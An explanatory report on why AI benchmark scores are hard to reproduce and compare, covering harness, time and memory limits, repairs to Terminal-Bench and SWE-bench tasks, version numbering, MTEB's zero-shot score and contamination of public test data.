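A company can update a commercial model without telling its users. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that MTEB relies on such services to keep providing the same version. A tester can get some evidence of a change by running a downloadable model alongside the commercial one. If both scores change later, the test set-up has probably changed, but if only the commercial score changes, the service is the more likely cause.

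Some models never become available to outsiders, and versioning cannot make comparisons with them reproducible. The LLaMA paper compares its models with Google's PaLM and DeepMind's Chinchilla using scores copied from the companies' reports, because LLaMA's developers could not run either model.

Model graders, which are language models that mark other models' answers, add another source of variation. In the five GLM-5.1 runs, 60.5% of the variance in the score came from formal checks of whether the agent had finished the task, so the grader's judgements contributed less. But five runs with the same grader can't show how scores would change if its developer replaced it with a new version. Testers should record the grader's version and prompt, and mark a set of stored answers with both the old and new versions before switching.

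### What else does an agent's score depend on?

An agent's score also depends on its harness and on the computer where it works. In *PRODUCTWEBBENCH* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of website changes, switching the harness moved a combined score by 8.1 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 10.5 points for GPT-5.5, while switching the model moved it by 5.1. This is another reason to name the harness beside the score, though a test of only two models, both fairly strong, doesn't show that harnesses generally matter more than models.

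*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists further causes of variation, including timeouts, service limits and rules for retrying failed requests. Some tasks may not run at all. According to Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems because of technical difficulties. If a model solved 70% of those 477, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%.

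For agents, the record should therefore also include:

- the name and version of the harness, and the tools it provides;
- an identifier for the exact computing environment;
- the time limit for each task;
- the guaranteed and maximum memory and processing power;
- the rules for internet access and retries;
- the number of attempts that ended in a timeout or a technical failure.

### How time limits change a comparison

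*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of time limits on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a repaired version of a benchmark for agents that use a computer's command line. More than half of the failed attempts had run out of time.

At the standard time limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with Codex than with Terminus-2. The researchers then raised the limits to as much as 32 times the original, so a 15-minute limit could become eight hours. Agents could stop as soon as they finished. Most of the 20-point gap closed, and the gap for GPT-5.4 mini fell from about 30 points to 5.

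Terminus-2 was therefore mainly slower, rather than unable to solve the tasks. Shi and colleagues' Harbor study also found that OpenAI's models did worse with Terminus-2, and its slowness may explain some of that difference. For GPT-5.4 mini, a small gap remained even with extra time.

Not every benchmark needs very long time limits, since a programmer waiting for a repair cares about speed and long runs cost more. Buchanan and colleagues published curves for a few combinations of model and harness, showing how many tasks each one solved as the limit increased. GLM 5.1 reached a high score with much less time than the others. With a curve like this, readers can choose the limit that suits them instead of relying on the one the benchmark designer chose.

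### Memory limits and infrastructure noise

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) began with a mismatch between the company's Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores and the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were also failing for technical reasons. Anthropic's system shut down a task as soon as it exceeded the recommended resources, while the leaderboard's system allowed short bursts above them.

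Anthropic ran the same Claude model with the same harness under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit. Technical failures fell from 5.8% to 0.5%, and the score rose by 6 points. The increase had two causes:

- Up to three times the recommended resources, technical failures fell to 2.1%, but the score hardly changed. Most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway.
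- Between three times the recommended resources and no limit, failures fell by another 1.6 points, but the score rose by almost 4. Fewer crashes can explain only part of that rise. The agent could also use methods that needed more memory, such as installing large packages.

One task requires the agent to fit a statistical model. Some AI models start by installing standard data-science packages, which can use up the memory before they have written any code. Others implement the mathematics themselves and stay within the limit. A strict memory limit favours the second approach, so it can change which AI model scores highest.

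The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten attempts each. Anthropic tested its own models most thoroughly, so the effect may differ for other companies' models. It also noticed that scores varied with the time of day, perhaps because its service was slower when busy, but it did not measure this.

Anthropic recommends giving each task a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher maximum, chosen so that scores are about the same at either level. It also advises readers to be sceptical of leads below 3 points unless the set-ups are documented and match. The 3-point rule is sensible for agent benchmarks, but the right threshold depends on how many tasks and runs the scores include.

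Terminal-Bench's maintainers used Anthropic's method to set the resources for version 4.0. They gave every task an eight-hour limit, and the leading models now rarely run out of time. Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes ran out. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, so even a generous limit can affect some models more than others.

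## How can a benchmark be repaired or extended without losing comparison with old scores?

A complete record lets people reproduce an old score, but it also preserves any mistakes in the tasks. If maintainers leave a faulty task alone, the error will affect every future score. If they correct it, new scores no longer measure quite the same thing as old ones, and readers can't tell whether a higher score comes from a better model or from the correction.

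Leaving a benchmark alone doesn't keep it stable either. Better agents find correct solutions that the designers didn't foresee and the tests reject, and the packages and websites that tasks rely on change after release. Buchanan and colleagues use the term "benchmark maintenance debt" for the resulting backlog of defects that maintainers must repair or remove to keep scores valid.

### Defects in a carefully checked benchmark

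Before release, the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 went through human review, an audit with language models and a search for ways to pass without doing the work. Within months, its public issue trackers still had more than 50 open reports of faulty tasks. Buchanan and colleagues audited the benchmark, and version 2.1 repairs 28 tasks, almost a third of the total. The faults in 14 of these had not been identified in earlier audits or public reports.

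| Kind of defect | Tasks affected | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch between instruction and verifier | 16 (57%) | The verifier, the code that decides whether the work is correct, checks something that the instruction doesn't ask for |
| Task drift | 12 (43%) | A package, website or other outside resource has changed since release |
| Environment fault | 8 (29%) | The task provides too little memory, time or disk space, or its software doesn't run reliably |

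The shares add up to more than 100% because some tasks had several defects. One of these was query-optimize, in which the agent has to speed up a database query. The verifier required the database file to stay byte-for-byte identical, but this requirement wasn't in the instruction, so an agent could write a fast, correct query and still fail because it had altered the file. The repair added the restriction to the instruction and allowed more time. Although these changes made the task fairer, the pass rate fell slightly, from 50.0% to 43.3%.

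Twelve tasks drifted because they relied on outside dependencies. The repairs removed the dependency where possible and otherwise fixed it at one version. Two of the 12 tasks, mteb-leaderboard and mteb-retrieve, involve MTEB, which is also a benchmark, so changes to one benchmark may break tasks in another.

Environment faults often arose because contributors set limits based on their own use. Some limits were so tight that even the reference solution reached them. Version 2.1 gives each such task at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and verifier need.

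### How the audit worked, and why people kept the last word

The audit used three AI agents and a final human review:

1. The first agent collected the task's files, records of earlier attempts and users' reports.
2. The second compared this evidence with a rubric, labelled any defect and drafted a repair.
3. The third challenged the label and ran the reference solution.
4. Maintainers examined the proposed change and decided whether to merge it.

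The workflow flagged 35 tasks, and the maintainers repaired 20 of them, a precision of 57.1%. The maintainers repaired 28 tasks in total, so the workflow's recall was 71.4%. If the agents had been able to merge their own changes, they could have altered 15 tasks that the maintainers left alone, and they would have missed eight that the maintainers repaired. The true performance may be worse, because the workflow had helped to produce the list of repairs used to judge it.

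Some proposed repairs also left the underlying problem in place. For example, a proposal might loosen a text-matching rule to accept one rejected answer without fixing the unclear instruction that led to it.

A trial on 34 tasks from a draft of Harbor-Index gives more independent evidence, because Harbor's team reviewed every task, including those the workflow hadn't flagged. The team confirmed 12 of the 14 flags. It also found defects that the workflow had missed, including a question with two plausible answers and a wrong reference answer in LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark. Finding such errors can require subject knowledge.

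The cheaper AI auditors labeled drift less consistently than any other defect, with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.21 to 0.41. Two stronger coding agents reached 0.80 on defect labels overall. The researchers therefore relied on running the reference solution to detect drift. This works when an outside change breaks the solution, but it would miss a change that makes the task easier, such as a web page that now contains the answer.

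Human review also takes a lot of time. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair of 731 programming tasks drawn from real software projects. AI-assisted audits flagged 200 tasks in the main round, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking the flags, about two hours per task. The engineers decided that the reported defect wasn't real in 45 of the tasks.

### What the repairs did to the scores

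Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents, each a combination of model and harness, on both versions of Terminal-Bench. Scores changed by up to 12 percentage points and ranks by up to three places. The rank correlation between the versions was 0.958, the value that would result if 12 of the agents had each moved two places. Some of these changes would probably have happened without any repairs, since agents' scores vary from run to run.

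Five tasks with mismatches accounted for 62.7% of the total change on the repaired tasks, with pass rates rising from 15% or less to more than 50%. On polyglot-c-py, the pass rate rose from 5% to 80% even though the repair changed only the tests. Agents had already been solving this task, but the old tests rejected their solutions.

Pass rates fell on ten of the 28 tasks. The largest fall was on overfull-hbox, from 53.3% to 36.7%. The old verifier had accepted wrong answers because a broken set-up left it without a correct answer to compare against.

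Averaged over all 89 tasks, these changes raised the typical score by about 4 points, but the effect varied by agent. Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Code rose three places, while the two weakest agents' scores fell. Of the 28 repaired tasks, 19 were hard, so making them solvable did little for agents that rarely solve hard tasks.

Both versions separated strong agents from weak ones in much the same way, but the ranking of agents with similar scores could change. With generous time limits, for example, GLM 5.1 solved eight more tasks on version 2.1 than on 2.0 and overtook GPT-5.4, whose result barely changed. A company that required a minimum score, such as 60%, could also have accepted an agent on one version and rejected it on the other.

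Claims about progress over time are the most vulnerable to changes in a benchmark, because they usually compare an old model's old score with a new model's new one. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) reports new results on a 2024 benchmark of office tasks such as sending emails and scheduling meetings. GPT-4, the best model in 2024, completed 43% of the tasks, and Claude Fable 5 completed 97.7%. But the benchmark changed between the two results. One task, for instance, involved moving a meeting back by two hours, which would have broken the prompt's rule against meetings that end after 6 p.m. The original scoring marked an agent wrong if it refused.

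To measure the effect of such corrections, Styles and Miller tested GPT-4 in the same way on both versions. It scored 49% on the old one and 57% on the new one. The improvement from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5 is about 55 points when measured from the published 2024 score, but only 41 on the corrected benchmark. That is still a very large gain, but about a quarter of the apparent improvement did not come from better models. Eight of the 14 points of difference come from the corrections, and the other six presumably come from a change in set-up. In 2024, models wrote each action as ordinary text for a program to interpret, whereas the 2026 runs used the models' built-in format for calling tools.

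### Should the maintainer change the instruction or the test?

When a task's instructions and tests don't match, changing either can remove the mismatch, but the choice affects how hard the task is. The Chinese company Z.ai released its own corrected version of Terminal-Bench 2.0, with instructions edited to state what the tests check. Terminal-Bench 2.1 more often changes the tests to accept any correct solution. Buchanan and colleagues prefer this because telling the agent what the tests check can give away part of the answer.

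Dan and colleagues took the opposite approach. When an instruction and its test disagreed, they changed the instruction and never the test. In one task, the agent had to work out an application's name, using the name of its folder if necessary. Two agents followed the instruction and reported "Sample.app", but the test required "Sample". The engineers added a sentence to the instruction telling the agent to remove the ".app" ending. They discarded tasks whose tests were faulty.

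Changing the test is usually better when the test enforces an arbitrary detail, and changing the instruction is better when the restriction is reasonable, as in query-optimize. A loosened test may accept wrong answers, so maintainers should try it on some known failures before release. If they change only the test, they can regrade saved work from old runs with the new test. If they change the instruction, they have to rerun the agents, because the agents might have acted differently if they had known the requirement.

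Dan and colleagues checked edited instructions by giving them to a second engineer who hadn't seen the original task or its reference solution. They kept an edit only if this engineer's program passed the hidden tests. A pass is good evidence that the edited instruction contains enough information, but the instruction could still reveal too much.

Repairs may also favour the models whose failures prompted them. Dan and colleagues found some defects by studying failed attempts by Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. This search could miss tests that wrongly reject solutions in another model's style. Opus 5 then scored highest on the repaired benchmark, at 99.4%. The bias is probably small, since only 39 of the 200 flagged tasks came from this search alone, but studying failures from more companies' models would reduce it.

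### Freeze, filter, refresh or repair

Maintainers have four main policies for an ageing benchmark, and many projects combine them.

| Policy | What it preserves | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze it | Direct comparison with old scores, as long as the tasks still run | Errors remain, and the best models may eventually solve nearly everything |
| Filter it to a checked subset | Comparison on the remaining tasks, if the old results for each task are available | Coverage, and sometimes many of the hardest tasks |
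| Refresh it with new items | Questions that models are less likely to have seen | A constant level of difficulty |
| Repair and renumber it | Coverage and, if the repairs are good, the intended difficulty | Direct comparison, as well as the time and money for reviews and new runs |

Freezing works best for a test that consists only of questions and answers, but even then the test's stated difficulty can quickly go out of date. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) tests knowledge of Taiwan with a selection of questions on which the models of August 2026 scored between 46.9% and 74.6%. It reports that by mid-October, 22 of the 108 models on its leaderboard scored above this range, and the best reached 91.6%. The benchmark still separated strong models from weak ones, but its stated difficulty had been accurate for only about six weeks.

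Agent benchmarks are harder to freeze because their tasks may depend on the outside world. To reduce this dependence, *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses its own versions of services such as Gmail and Slack, so that a new page layout or a block on automated visitors won't change a task. These copies make runs easier to repeat, but they can become less realistic as the real services change.

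Sometimes copying is impractical. *CI-Repair-Bench* (Muna, Rafi and Chen, 2026) tests whether models can repair failures in the automatic checks that software projects run after each change. The checks run on GitHub's machines, and some of the software they need eventually disappears. The builders then switch to the closest set-up that still works and, if this causes new failures, update the reference solution. The task's purpose stays the same, but the model has to do slightly different work, so the old score may no longer be comparable.

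Removing bad tasks is the easiest fix, because anyone who has the old results for each task can recalculate scores for the remaining ones without running a model again. OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified this way, selecting 500 of SWE-bench's 2,294 tasks after professional developers had checked them. Removing tasks does more harm to a small benchmark. Terminal-Bench would have kept only 61 tasks if its maintainers had removed the 28 faulty ones, 19 of which were hard. The standard error of a score near 50% would have risen from 5.3 to 6.4 points, and the remaining tasks would have been easier on average. For SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues discarded 89 tasks and repaired 391. The 642 tasks that remained were still enough for fairly precise scores.

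LiveBench and LiveCodeBench use the third policy and continually add new problems, mainly to limit contamination. An unchanged model's score can then fall because the latest problems are harder. Adding problems also doesn't fix older tasks that break. Shi and colleagues charted progress on LiveCodeBench using historical scores from live evaluations and their own runs on a fixed set, version 6. Their chart can show the general direction of progress, but a gap between an old score and a new one may partly reflect different problems.

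Repair suits agent benchmarks best because each task takes a lot of work to build and a small correction can often make a flawed one usable. But several teams may repair the same benchmark separately. By late 2026, SWE-Bench Pro existed in three versions: the original, V2 and SWE-Bench Pro Verified, which has changes to 102 tasks. The name "SWE-Bench Pro" alone therefore no longer identifies what a score measures.

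### How MTEB kept two English versions

MTEB's maintainers avoided this confusion when they made its English benchmark faster. Enevoldsen and colleagues named the new benchmark MTEB(eng, v2) and the original MTEB(eng, v1). The maintainers now call the original the legacy version, but users can still run it with the mteb package.

Enevoldsen and colleagues also ran the same models on both versions. If the maintainers had replaced the old benchmark under the same name, the three small English models that did worse on the second version would have appeared to get worse. With both sets of results, readers can see that the test changed. Keeping both versions also lets developers advertise whichever score is more flattering, so the version number has to appear with every score.

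MTEB's software releases caused more trouble because some of them broke the project's numbering rule. As Chung and colleagues set it out, a change that is incompatible with users' existing code requires a new major version, such as 2.0. A minor version, such as 1.1, can add tasks but mustn't affect existing results. A patch, such as 1.0.1, only fixes bugs or documentation. During the expansion to more languages, incompatible changes were released without a new major version, some of them in patches, so even a routine update could stop a developer's program from working. This frustrated users, and the maintainers have since put more emphasis on compatibility with older versions.

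Even when maintainers follow this rule, it doesn't tell readers whether scores are comparable, because a bug fix can change a score without breaking anyone's code. The version numbers of JP-TL-Bench, a test of translation between Japanese and English, do indicate comparability. The benchmark compares each model's translations with those of 20 fixed reference models. According to *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), scores remain comparable after a patch and roughly comparable after a minor version, but not directly comparable after a major version, which introduces a new set of reference models.

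This system is better for people who read leaderboards, but maintainers should check that a change has only a small effect on scores before they call it a patch. WorkBench's corrections changed the wording or the correct answer in only 56 of 690 tasks, and other fixes affected whether correct work could pass in about 35 to 40 more. Together, these changes raised GPT-4's score by eight points.

### Can a formula convert old scores into new ones?

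Adding a fixed correction to every old score would be convenient. Educational testers do something similar when they link two versions of an exam using anchors, which are questions or test-takers that both versions share. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) points out that this is easier with models than with people, because having every person answer every question is rarely practical.

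For Terminal-Bench, the line that best fits the 19 agents' scores is

new score = 2.1 + 1.04 × old score.

The formula would convert an old score of 60% to about 64.5%. But Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Code scored more than 7 points higher on the new version than the formula predicts, so a correction that is right on average can still be badly wrong for a particular agent.

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined a similar change in the time horizon measure from the research organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete half the time, based on how long they take people. Seven models had results on both version 1.0 and version 1.1. If the new version had multiplied every horizon by the same amount, a plot of new horizons against old on logarithmic scales would have a slope of 1, but Costa found a slope of 1.206. At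 that slope, a model with eight times another's horizon on the old version would have about 12 times its horizon on the new one, so no single correction factor fits all the models.

The slope's 95% confidence interval runs from 1.021 to 1.390, so the factor of eight could become anything from 8.4 to 18. Costa calculated that reliably detecting a 10% departure from a slope of 1 would take about 31 shared models in this case, and about 23 for a comparison of MMLU with its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Few maintainers can afford to rerun that many models on an agent benchmark. Costa therefore recommends choosing the shared models in advance so that they cover the whole range of scores and come from different model families.

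Unchanged tasks can also serve as anchors, without rerunning old agents if their results for each task are public. Suppose an old agent solved 43 of Terminal-Bench's 61 unchanged tasks and 7 of the 28 faulty ones, for a score of 56%. A new agent solves 46 of the unchanged tasks and 11 of the repaired ones, for a score of 64%. The new agent scores 8 points higher overall, but only about 5 points higher on the unchanged tasks. Comparing the unchanged tasks is fairer if the two runs used the same resources, but these tasks are easier on average and may not show an improvement on hard ones.

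### Rules for changing a benchmark

Maintainers should publish a new numbered release for every change that could affect a score, and should never edit an old release. The maintenance rules in *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting harmful add-ons for agents, are a useful example. A new data source or a corrected label requires a new release, but a new leaderboard entry doesn't, because the test stays the same.

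Each release needs a public list of the changes to every task and the reasons for them. Buchanan and colleagues also published the old and new pass rates for each repaired task, so a reader can see which repairs moved the scores. Five of the 28 repaired tasks caused most of the change, which readers couldn't have learned from a note that the maintainers had "fixed 28 tasks".

Before publishing a revised benchmark, maintainers should run several older models on both versions with the same harness and limits. Testing a single model, as was done with GPT-4 on WorkBench, is enough to show that scores have shifted, but not whether they shifted equally for all models. A small project could test one weak, one average and one strong model from different companies, and repeat the runs to separate the effect of the repairs from chance.

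The old version should stay runnable so people can check or extend earlier work. For an agent benchmark, this means storing the packages, files and web pages along with the tasks, since the instructions alone won't recreate the test once the packages, files or pages have changed.

Finally, a ranking should contain results from only one version of a benchmark. It is easy to mix versions even with careful labelling. Styles and Miller advise against comparing WorkBench scores from 2024 and 2026 directly, but their main chart shows GPT-4's original 43% beside the new results, with the difference explained in the caption. When no comparable old score exists, it is better to leave the comparison out, as Shi and colleagues did for seven of Harbor's 54 benchmarks, including FinanceAgent and GAIA2, because they couldn't find public results with the same metric and tasks.

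## Do public test data make scores less trustworthy?

When a benchmark's data are online, anyone can rerun the test to check a score, but they can also train a model on the data. The model's score may then rise without a matching improvement on new problems, making it a poorer guide to how the model will perform elsewhere. Rerunning the test won't reveal this because it will give the same high score.

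### How training can inflate a score

The most direct form of contamination is a test question or its answer in the training data. This can happen by accident because developers train language models on huge amounts of text and code from the web. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that when researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash only the identifier of a SWE-bench problem, the model reproduced details of the problem description and the official solution, including the line numbers.

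A developer can also train a model on the same dataset without using any of the test questions, because many datasets have a training split for teaching models and a separate test split for scoring them. Banking77's training questions, for example, come from the same bank's customers as its test questions and cover the same 77 intents. If an embedding model was trained on the training questions, its score may be a fair estimate of how well it would work for that bank, but is probably too high for a company with different customers.

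A developer of the Arctic Embed models described this problem in the discussion of *Zero shot*, a pull request to MTEB by the GitHub user x-tabdeveloping (2025). Some competing models did well on MIRACL, a multilingual search benchmark, but much worse on CLEF, a little-known benchmark that their developers had not used for training. The comment came from a competitor, and the benchmarks may differ in other ways, but overfitting would produce this pattern.

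Developers can also tune a model to a leaderboard's format. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked downloadable language models from 2023 to 2025, used public prompts and scoring code. One early test, GSM8K, was a set of school mathematics problems. The worked examples in the prompt ended with four hash signs and the answer, and the scoring program looked for a number after those signs. A model that solved a problem but ended its answer differently got no credit. Its developer could raise its score by training it to use this ending, without making it better at mathematics.

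Prompt format can greatly affect scores. GPT-NeoX's score on ARC fell to the level of random guessing under an unfamiliar prompt style. Training a model on a benchmark's format isn't necessarily cheating, since users also want models to follow instructions, but it makes comparisons misleading if only some developers do it.

### MTEB's zero-shot score

MTEB's maintainers wanted readers to see how much of a benchmark a model had practised on. "Zero-shot" here means that a model faces a dataset that its developers did not use for training. Chung and colleagues define a model's zero-shot score as

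z = 1 − n_train / n_total,

where n_train is the number of the benchmark's datasets that the developers trained the model on, and n_total is the number of datasets in the benchmark.

The second English version of MTEB has 41 datasets. A model's zero-shot score is the share of these datasets that it was not trained on, so a model trained on two of them scores 1 − 2/41, or about 95%, and a model trained on 20 scores 51%. Chung and colleagues report a score of 95% for e5-mistral-7b-instruct. They take its strong results across the benchmark as a sign that it generalises well, which is reasonable because it was trained on only two of the datasets.

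The formula depends on what developers disclose. If a company leaves a dataset off its list, the model's zero-shot score will be too high, and outsiders usually cannot check. If the company publishes no list, nobody can calculate the score.

The formula also treats related datasets as unrelated. For example, a model trained on FEVER has already seen documents that appear in ClimateFEVER, but the formula counts only FEVER. The formula also does not distinguish training on a dataset's training split from training on its test questions, which is much worse.

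It also matters which datasets a developer trained on. According to *Steering beyond Language* (2026), the 41 datasets include ten for retrieval but only two for reranking and one for summarisation. A model trained on both reranking datasets would still have a zero-shot score of 95%, but none of its reranking results would be zero-shot. A reader choosing a model for reranking would need the names of the training datasets as well as the percentage.

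A low zero-shot score doesn't show how much training on the benchmark's datasets helped, because the formula only counts them. Developers can measure the effect by training a second version of the model without those datasets and publishing both sets of results. The Arctic Embed developer praised Google's paper on its Gecko model for including a zero-shot version.

### Should a leaderboard hide models that trained on its datasets?

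In January 2025, MTEB's maintainers added a filter based on this information to their leaderboard. By default, the leaderboard showed only models with a zero-shot score of 100% and models whose training data was unknown, which it marked with a warning sign. Users could choose a stricter filter that also hid the marked models, or turn filtering off.

Before the maintainers merged the change, one contributor argued that the default should hide the unknown models too, because showing them encouraged companies to keep their data secret. Kenneth Enevoldsen was concerned that this would leave too few models on most of the benchmarks. Users who couldn't find the commercial models they wanted might turn the filter off or go to another leaderboard. The contributor also suggested a compromise in which companies would certify that they hadn't trained on the benchmark, without revealing their training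 data. That would still have relied on trust, but a company that lied would have made a specific false statement.

Users objected that the default filter penalized disclosure, because it hid models whose developers admitted to training on one dataset but kept models whose developers disclosed nothing. On the second English version, for example, the filter would have hidden e5-mistral-7b-instruct because of two datasets out of 41.

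Chung and colleagues accepted that the filter was too restrictive and replaced it with a "more granular approach", which gives users information about a model's training without hiding strong models whose training was disclosed. Futurum Group's *Does the New MTEB Leaderboard Set a New Standard* notes that users of the rebuilt leaderboard can see whether a model was trained on benchmark data.

This is fairer to honest developers, and it lets readers decide how much overlap matters for their purpose. But it gives secretive companies little reason to change, because a developer whose model would get a zero-shot score of 50% may prefer to have the score listed as unknown.

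### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

Each of SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems comes from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of the problem and the code as it was before the fix. It then has to write a solution that passes tests it can't see during the run. However, the tests and official solutions are public, so they can end up in training data.

OpenAI built this version of SWE-bench in 2024 by having three software experts review each of 1,699 problems. AI companies widely used it to report progress. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped publishing its scores on it and advised other developers to do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI had investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models.

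OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%).

| Fault | Share of audited problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests require a particular implementation | 35.5% | Tests for the pylint project import a function called "get_annotation", a name that the description doesn't mention |
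| The tests check for features that the description leaves out | 18.8% | A problem from SymPy, a mathematics library, describes one bug, but the tests cover three |
| Other faults | 5.1% | – |

OpenAI audited only problems that were difficult for a strong model, and faulty problems are more common among these, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 faulty problems alone make up 16.4% of the benchmark, well above the 5–10% error rate that Epoch AI had previously estimated, according to its page on *SWE-bench Verified*. A model that solved all the other problems and none of these would score 83.6%, so the leading models may have had little room left for genuine improvement.

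OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems during training. It first noticed this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description didn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it had learned this parameter from a later version of Django, the software project it was working on.

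Contamination and faulty tests can make each other worse. A capable programmer who has never seen the solution would probably fail a faulty test, so the score partly measures how well a model has memorized the project's history.

To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every problem. GPT-5 was given the official solution and 15 turns to find a prompt that would make the other model reproduce what it had memorized. Another model then checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't included too much of the answer. All three models could reproduce solutions or exact details of the descriptions for some problems.

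This is strong evidence that all three had been trained on some of the material. It is much weaker evidence of how much contamination raised their scores, since a model may have memorized the solution to a problem it could have solved anyway. OpenAI relied on both this evidence and the faulty tests to conclude that the benchmark no longer measured progress well.

Passing the tests does not guarantee that a solution is good. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed solutions that had passed and would have rejected many of them. Keeping the tests secret would not have solved this problem.

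### Hidden test sets

The Arctic Embed developer argued that the best way to prevent overfitting is to keep the test data private. MTEB's maintainers partly adopted this approach in October 2025 with the Retrieval Embedding Benchmark (RTEB), which covers fields such as law, healthcare, finance and programming. Hugging Face's *Introducing RTEB* (2025) lists 20 open datasets, which anyone can download, and 13 private ones, which only the maintainers can run models on. For each private dataset, the maintainers publish a description, statistics and a few sample queries and documents.

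Using both open and private datasets lets readers compare a model's results on the two. Suppose model A scores 70 on the open datasets and 60 on the private ones, while model B scores 66 and 62. If the only difference were that the private datasets are harder, both models should lose roughly the same amount. A's extra loss of six points is a reason to suspect that it has overfitted to the open data. Hugging Face reported that some models scored notably lower on the private datasets.

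But such a drop can have other causes. By Hugging Face's labels, seven of the 13 private datasets are in German, French or Japanese, as are three of the 20 open ones (a fourth open dataset covers 18 languages). A reader of the announcement commented that models built only for English tended to do worse on the private datasets. Their weakness in other languages could explain this without any overfitting. A better test would compare open and private datasets in the same language and field.

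Some of the private datasets also come from public sources. One is based on TAT-QA, a public set of financial questions, and another uses material from FiQA, which is also an MTEB task. A third contains functions from public GitHub code. The maintainers keep their selection of queries and documents secret, but the underlying text may have been in a model's training data. Testing commercial models creates another risk, because the maintainers have to send the private text to the company's servers to get the vectors.

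Hidden data make a benchmark much less reproducible, since outsiders can't rerun the test or look for wrong labels. They have to trust the maintainers, who have promised not to publish models trained on the private datasets and to test models on those datasets only through public channels. The benchmark is also less simple to use, because a developer has to ask the maintainers for a private result.

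By the end of November 2026, the maintainers had "temporarily removed" the column for RTEB's private scores, according to MTEB's *RTEB Multilingual* page. MTEB's code now calculates the ranking from the open datasets alone. While this lasts, a model that has overfitted to the open datasets won't rank lower for doing badly on the private ones.

### New problems

Another remedy is to use problems written after the developers collected their training data, as LiveBench and LiveCodeBench do by adding new ones. This lets the maintainers publish older problems, so outsiders can check them. But it weakens reproducibility over time, because next year's score comes from a different test. It can also reduce diversity, because only some fields produce a steady supply of new problems with clear answers. Programming contests regularly provide them, but someone would have to write and check new search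 queries in Manx or Walloon.

A newer benchmark can reduce contamination. When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro. The same search for memorized solutions found fewer and milder cases in SWE-Bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete official solution word for word.

SWE-Bench Pro was still unreliable. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on the benchmark's 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A later audit flagged 200 of the problems as broken, and a separate review by engineers flagged 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark in July 2026. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, describes an earlier independent audit of the whole set that classified 15–24% of the problems as unsolvable.

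If the 30% of problems that OpenAI estimates were broken had been impossible to pass, no model could have scored more than 70%. The leading model did, so it must have passed about a third of them if the estimate is right. Some had tests that accepted incomplete solutions. In others, the model may have guessed or remembered an unstated requirement. New problems reduce the chance that a model has seen the answer, but they give maintainers less time to find such faults before people start to rely on the scores.

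Maintainers can also make it less likely that developers train on a public dataset by accident. OpenAI recommends protecting the files with a password and adding canary strings, which are unusual pieces of text that developers can search for when they clean their training data. These precautions take little effort and let anyone rerun the test, but they don't stop a developer from training on it deliberately.

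### Trusted evaluators

An independent organisation can run the models itself instead of accepting developers' scores. This prevents developers from choosing the settings that give the highest scores or reporting only their best run. However, it makes the benchmark less simple and extensible than one that anyone can run on any model, because developers have to wait for the evaluator, which can run only a limited number of tests.

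When Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified on its own computers, it blocks internet access and deletes the part of each project's history that came after the original problem, because an agent could find the official solution there. These measures stop an agent from looking up the answer in either place during a run, but they can't remove what a model has already learned. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

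An evaluator's own choices also affect the scores. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its agent harness, computing environment and token limits, and scores improved significantly. It retested the most important models and removed the older results from its default chart. It also gave the new set-up its own version number and published a list of changes, so readers could see why the scores had changed.

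Trusted evaluators offer more protection against contamination when they control the test data. For GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the results. OpenAI acknowledges that this takes a lot of resources, which would make it hard to extend to hundreds of tasks in many languages. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in its own models' scores, so an evaluator without one would be easier to trust.
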